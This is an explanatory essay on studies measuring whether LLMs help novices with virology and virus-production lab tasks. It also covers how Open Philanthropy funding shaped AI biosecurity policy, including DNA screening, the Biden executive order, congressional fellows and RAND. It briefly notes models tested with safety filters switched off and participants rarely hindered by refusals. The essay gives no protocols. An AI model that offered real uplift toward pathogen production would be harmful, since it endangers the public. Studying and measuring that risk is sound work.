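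Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, gave 57 novices biology tasks to do on a computer, with either LLMs or the internet alone, a comparison the 2023 exercises lacked. They allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The LLMs raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

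Novices with LLMs scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average, while novices without them scored 5.1%. The LLMs on their own often did better than novices using them. Refusals hindered participants much less than they had hindered RAND's teams, as about 90% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

These are large effects, though only ten people took the written tests, and they switched between working with and without LLMs on a fixed schedule instead of at random. The exception was a long virology task in which everyone received the most relevant scientific paper at the start. Novices with LLMs scored 53.4% on it, and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that providing the paper had removed the LLMs' advantage. If so, much of the benefit on such tasks may come from finding the right source, which would fit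 1a3orn's criticism. However, participants in that task had accidentally received incomplete instructions, so the result is less reliable than the others.

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading LLMs with their safety filters switched off. Participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

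Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts had expected 27%, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could have missed a real effect.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean LLMs made success less likely, to 2.62 times. People with LLMs also got further through the intermediate steps. LLMs most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

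The trial may underestimate what beginners could do with more practice. Participants had four hours of training with LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model spot a problem. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, warned that people may need time to learn to use AI well and that others may build tools that make it more useful. More capable models have also come out since the trial ended.

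The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

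Some of the early researchers' predictions held up. Gopal and colleagues predicted that models would become more capable and make fewer things up, and within two years the best ones were outscoring virologists on questions about the virologists' own work. RAND's warning that its finding might not last also looks justified, although answering test questions is a different task from planning an attack. Soice and colleagues made the boldest prediction, that LLMs would put pandemic viruses within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. The Active Site trial is evidence against this for the models of mid-2025, since about 95% of participants with LLMs failed to complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory.

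The trial gave less support to Sandbrink's guess that AI would help least with physical technique. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, which takes careful handling and a trained eye. In that task, 68.8% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The LLMs were much less useful for choosing the right pieces of DNA, which depends mostly on information, because they often got the sequences wrong.

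## Policy documents and reporting on what the money influenced

Open Philanthropy's grantees worked on policy as well as running experiments. NTI wrote proposals, RAND advised the White House, and a fellowship programme placed people in Congress. Journalists and politicians have accused Open Philanthropy of buying influence over American AI policy. There is good evidence that some grantees, especially RAND, had influence, but little evidence that Open Philanthropy told them what to say.

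### NTI's report and DNA synthesis screening

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, set out NTI's view of the risk and how to address it. They interviewed more than 30 experts and held an online workshop in August 2023. The recommendations are their own, and they did not seek consensus.

The report makes more cautious claims about the risk from chatbots than Soice and colleagues had made a few months earlier. The experts disagreed about the size of the risk, and some doubted that a chatbot would help much more than a search engine or a video of the laboratory work. Carter and colleagues thought that LLMs could introduce a malicious beginner to dangerous pathogens, but that money, equipment, materials and practical skill would remain serious barriers. Biological design tools might eventually produce agents more harmful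 than natural ones, though nobody knew whether or when they could reliably design something as complex as a pathogen.

The report made six recommendations:

- an international "AI-Bio Forum" where AI developers and biosecurity experts would work out safeguards
- national regulation that can change much faster, for example through shorter rule-making procedures
- wide use of existing safeguards, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and controlling who has access to them
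- research on less proven safeguards, such as limiting access to design tools, computing power or data
- stronger checks at the point where a digital design becomes a physical thing, including DNA synthesis screening
- more investment in pandemic preparedness, including AI tools for early detection

NTI had the longest record on DNA synthesis. It had already worked on safeguards and set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. Many DNA companies screened orders, mostly voluntarily, by looking for similarity to known dangerous sequences. A design tool might produce an unfamiliar sequence that does the same harm, so Carter and colleagues wanted screening software that predicts what a sequence does. They also wanted governments to require screening by law and to extend customer checks to other suppliers, such as contract laboratories.

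The paper's acknowledgements list Fidelity Charitable as a supporter of the work and do not mention Open Philanthropy. Fidelity Charitable manages accounts through which other people give, so its name doesn't reveal the original donor. Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant to NTI, which listed gene synthesis as a priority, may have paid for some of the staff time. Jaime Yassif, one of the paper's five authors, had run Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme before joining NTI.

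### The executive order and what became of it

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. NTI released its report the same day, so the published version can't have shaped the order, though officials may have heard the ideas earlier. Yassif welcomed the order's biosecurity elements in NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*.

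The order called for DNA synthesis screening and a report to the president on how AI might affect biological risk, according to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that depended heavily on Open Philanthropy funding. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the details of the screening the following April.

The framework was weaker than what NTI had asked for. It only recommended that DNA companies screen their orders. To put pressure on them, federal agencies were to require, within 180 days, that anyone with federal research money buy only from companies that followed the framework. Buyers using private money could still order from other companies. The framework also built on recent guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, so NTI was not the only possible source of the idea.

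Donald Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he also told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. But in May 2025 he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework for DNA synthesis screening, rather than ending it. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the new version was to make screening verifiable and ensure that providers complied. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health agency ASPR, announces the change but gives no new version.

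Trump opposed Biden's AI rules but kept the aim of screening and asked for better enforcement. Support for screening evidently extended well beyond Open Philanthropy's grantees.

### Fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), the best-known account of Open Philanthropy's influence, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows were placed by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of the technology policy fellowship Open Philanthropy funded in January 2022.

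Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the majority leader's main partners on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked in Richard Blumenthal's office while Blumenthal was proposing to require licences for AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has policy interests.

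Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. However, Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

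The senators' offices mostly played down the fellows' role. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy and worked mainly on a national commission on biotechnology. Heinrich's office said the senator made the decisions and senior staff supervised the fellow. The offices have an obvious reason to say this, but Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to suit Open Philanthropy.

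Open Philanthropy's Levine would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant, and Horizon's Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's income came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also found one at the Commerce Department's export control bureau who had studied whether export controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks". Horizon told the newspaper that host offices decided what fellows worked on and that it had many donors across the political spectrum.

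Open Philanthropy had published the fellowship grant, and Horizon's website showed where its fellows worked, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in writing, in a summary of Politico's investigation for *Fortune*, that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had the better complaint that paying fellows through Horizon obscured the source of the money. He wanted full disclosure.

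### RAND's part in the executive order

RAND is the clearest case of a grantee influencing policy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, sent contacts at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that Alstott made this request because the plan was unfinished.

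In September Alstott told a Senate subcommittee about the dangers of AI, especially for biosecurity. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND gave its advice before it published the finding of its own experiment, in January 2024, that chatbots gave attackers no measurable benefit. However, much of the advice was about future models, which the experiment could not test.

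Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, concerned the executive order. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to the letter, Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate.

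Cruz was a hostile critic. In his letter, he also accused RAND of helping to censor social media and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. But RAND has not denied contributing to Biden's executive order. Its spokesperson, Hiday, at first said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. He also defended the work as RAND's normal business of doing research and sharing it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

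In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the next week, the Washington Examiner reported. RAND told Fox News in 2025 (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied expertise when policymakers asked. Both statements can be true if RAND's researchers did the work without him.

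The influence of Open Philanthropy's money on RAND's advice is harder to show. Hiday said that the gifts did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict rules kept funders from influencing its analysis. The dates partly support him. Alstott was circulating a detailed plan by 19 April 2023, the same month as Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND that year and a month before the biosecurity gift. He had probably formed his main views before RAND received the money. The gifts may still have helped RAND hire people to develop those views and present them to officials.

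### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Critics also suspected that Open Philanthropy's network was helping AI companies in which its founders or staff had an interest. Politico documented many connections:

- Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
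- Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic in September 2023.
- Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led an investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, the year before.

Muehlhauser's position matters most for tracing the grants because Open Philanthropy (2024) says he recommended a later $2.5 million gift to RAND. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed Matheny's place on the trust for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

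Licensing was the policy suspected of benefiting the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that it would protect a few large companies from competition because only they could cope with it. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Raji's argument is more convincing as economics, since a rich company can more easily bear a fixed cost of compliance. But Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, while Alstott and Matheny supported it, which weakens the case that the network was working for Anthropic.

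The newest documents concern computer chips, not biology. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) showed that Matheny, while at the White House in 2021 and 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, under a law that allows such staff loans. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported. He told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

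The article also reported that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer stops him from profiting personally, but the charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader accusation in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money", much of it from Open Philanthropy. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show one funder's effect. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating,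 bias and jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work and that leaders of both parties shared its concern about AI's risks.

Six months later, Trump's administration was considering a system for examining advanced models before their release. According to Fortune (2026), this was mainly because a new Anthropic model, Mythos, could find and exploit computer security weaknesses. The administration was openly hostile to Open Philanthropy's network but had started to share one of its concerns, though more over hacking than biology.

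### The money behind one paper's citations

1a3orn's accusation in *Propaganda or Science* was about research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, and 1a3orn followed its citations on biological risk. Some led to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had warned that models without safeguards might soon help attackers, but had not published the data behind its warning. Only two citations led to research papers on chatbots and biological weapons. One was the class exercise by Soice and colleagues, and the other was Sandbrink's overview, which contained no experiment.

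Many of the organisations and people involved had received money from Open Philanthropy. These are 1a3orn's figures:

| Recipient | Connection to the citations | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the class exercise in a paper of its own | At least $4 million |
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the class exercise | About $1.4 million |
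| Helena | Issued a statement on AI and biosecurity | About $500,000 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Wrote the overview | $77,000 |

Helena's statement and Sandbrink's overview also cited the one-hour class exercise. Much of the evidence of danger in these documents came from that exercise, but a reader who saw them all might think that several groups had found evidence independently.

1a3orn offered two possible explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous but funded experiments without the comparison group needed to answer the question, and policy organisations then overstated the results. In the second, it wanted research just good enough for a footnote in papers arguing for a ban on open models. 1a3orn acknowledged that the truth might lie between the two. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*,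 a discussion of the post on another forum, argued that Open Philanthropy would not deserve support under either explanation.

The criticism of the citations largely holds up. A co-author of the policy paper said the criticism was valid on the quality of the biological evidence and on how strongly the paper had presented it. Other readers objected that the paper did not say existing models were too dangerous to release. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but noted that the paper also advised readers to assume the next generation might pose extreme risks.

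The funding pattern is weaker evidence of bias. Open Philanthropy supported so much of this small field that almost any paper's citations would lead back to its grantees, whether or not the money had biased anyone. To detect bias, 1a3orn needed to compare funded researchers with similar researchers who had other sources of income. 1a3orn criticized the experiments for lacking a comparison group, but the funding argument also lacks one.

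### Choosing grantees, directing research and determining results

The dispute conflates three claims: that Open Philanthropy chose whom to support, that it directed what they studied, and that it determined what they concluded.

Nobody disputes that it chose its grantees, and it did so partly for their interests and judgement, as with Matheny.

The evidence that Open Philanthropy directed its grantees' research is mixed. An anonymous employee of one research organisation it funded wrote in reply to 1a3orn that, in a year and a half, they had heard of only one request for specific work, a project of Karnofsky's on safety standards. This is one person's account, and their employer depended on the money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had planned to help the Johns Hopkins center choose its projects, but no public document shows that it asked anyone to run the 2023 chatbot experiments.

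There is better evidence against the claim that the money determined grantees' conclusions. A reader of *Propaganda or Science* pointed to Open Philanthropy-funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, because the hard parts of making a weapon are testing how an agent spreads in the real world and dispersing it, and AI helps with neither. 1a3orn had also cited a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, another grantee, which argued that developing a weapon is a far greater obstacle than knowing how to make one.

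RAND's experiment is another counterexample. Before the results came out, 1a3orn complained that RAND had barred its teams from using printed books. Chatbots had probably learned from textbooks, so the rule favored the teams that had a chatbot. Those teams still did no better than the others, and Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND afterwards. But the result was not very awkward for people worried mainly about future models, so it is only a modest test of RAND's independence.

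Neither of 1a3orn's explanations quite fits the hackathon's lack of a comparison group. Gopal and colleagues left one out deliberately, so it was not simply an oversight. After the criticism, one of them said the team was considering adding a group that could use only the internet. The omission looks more like a poor decision by the researchers than an instruction from their funder.

Open Philanthropy could still have shifted the debate without directing anyone's work. The Washington Examiner observed that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that this can give wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy. If a funder pays ten researchers who already worry about AI and biology, and nobody pays the sceptics, policymakers will mostly hear from the worried ones, even if every researcher is honest and free to choose a subject.
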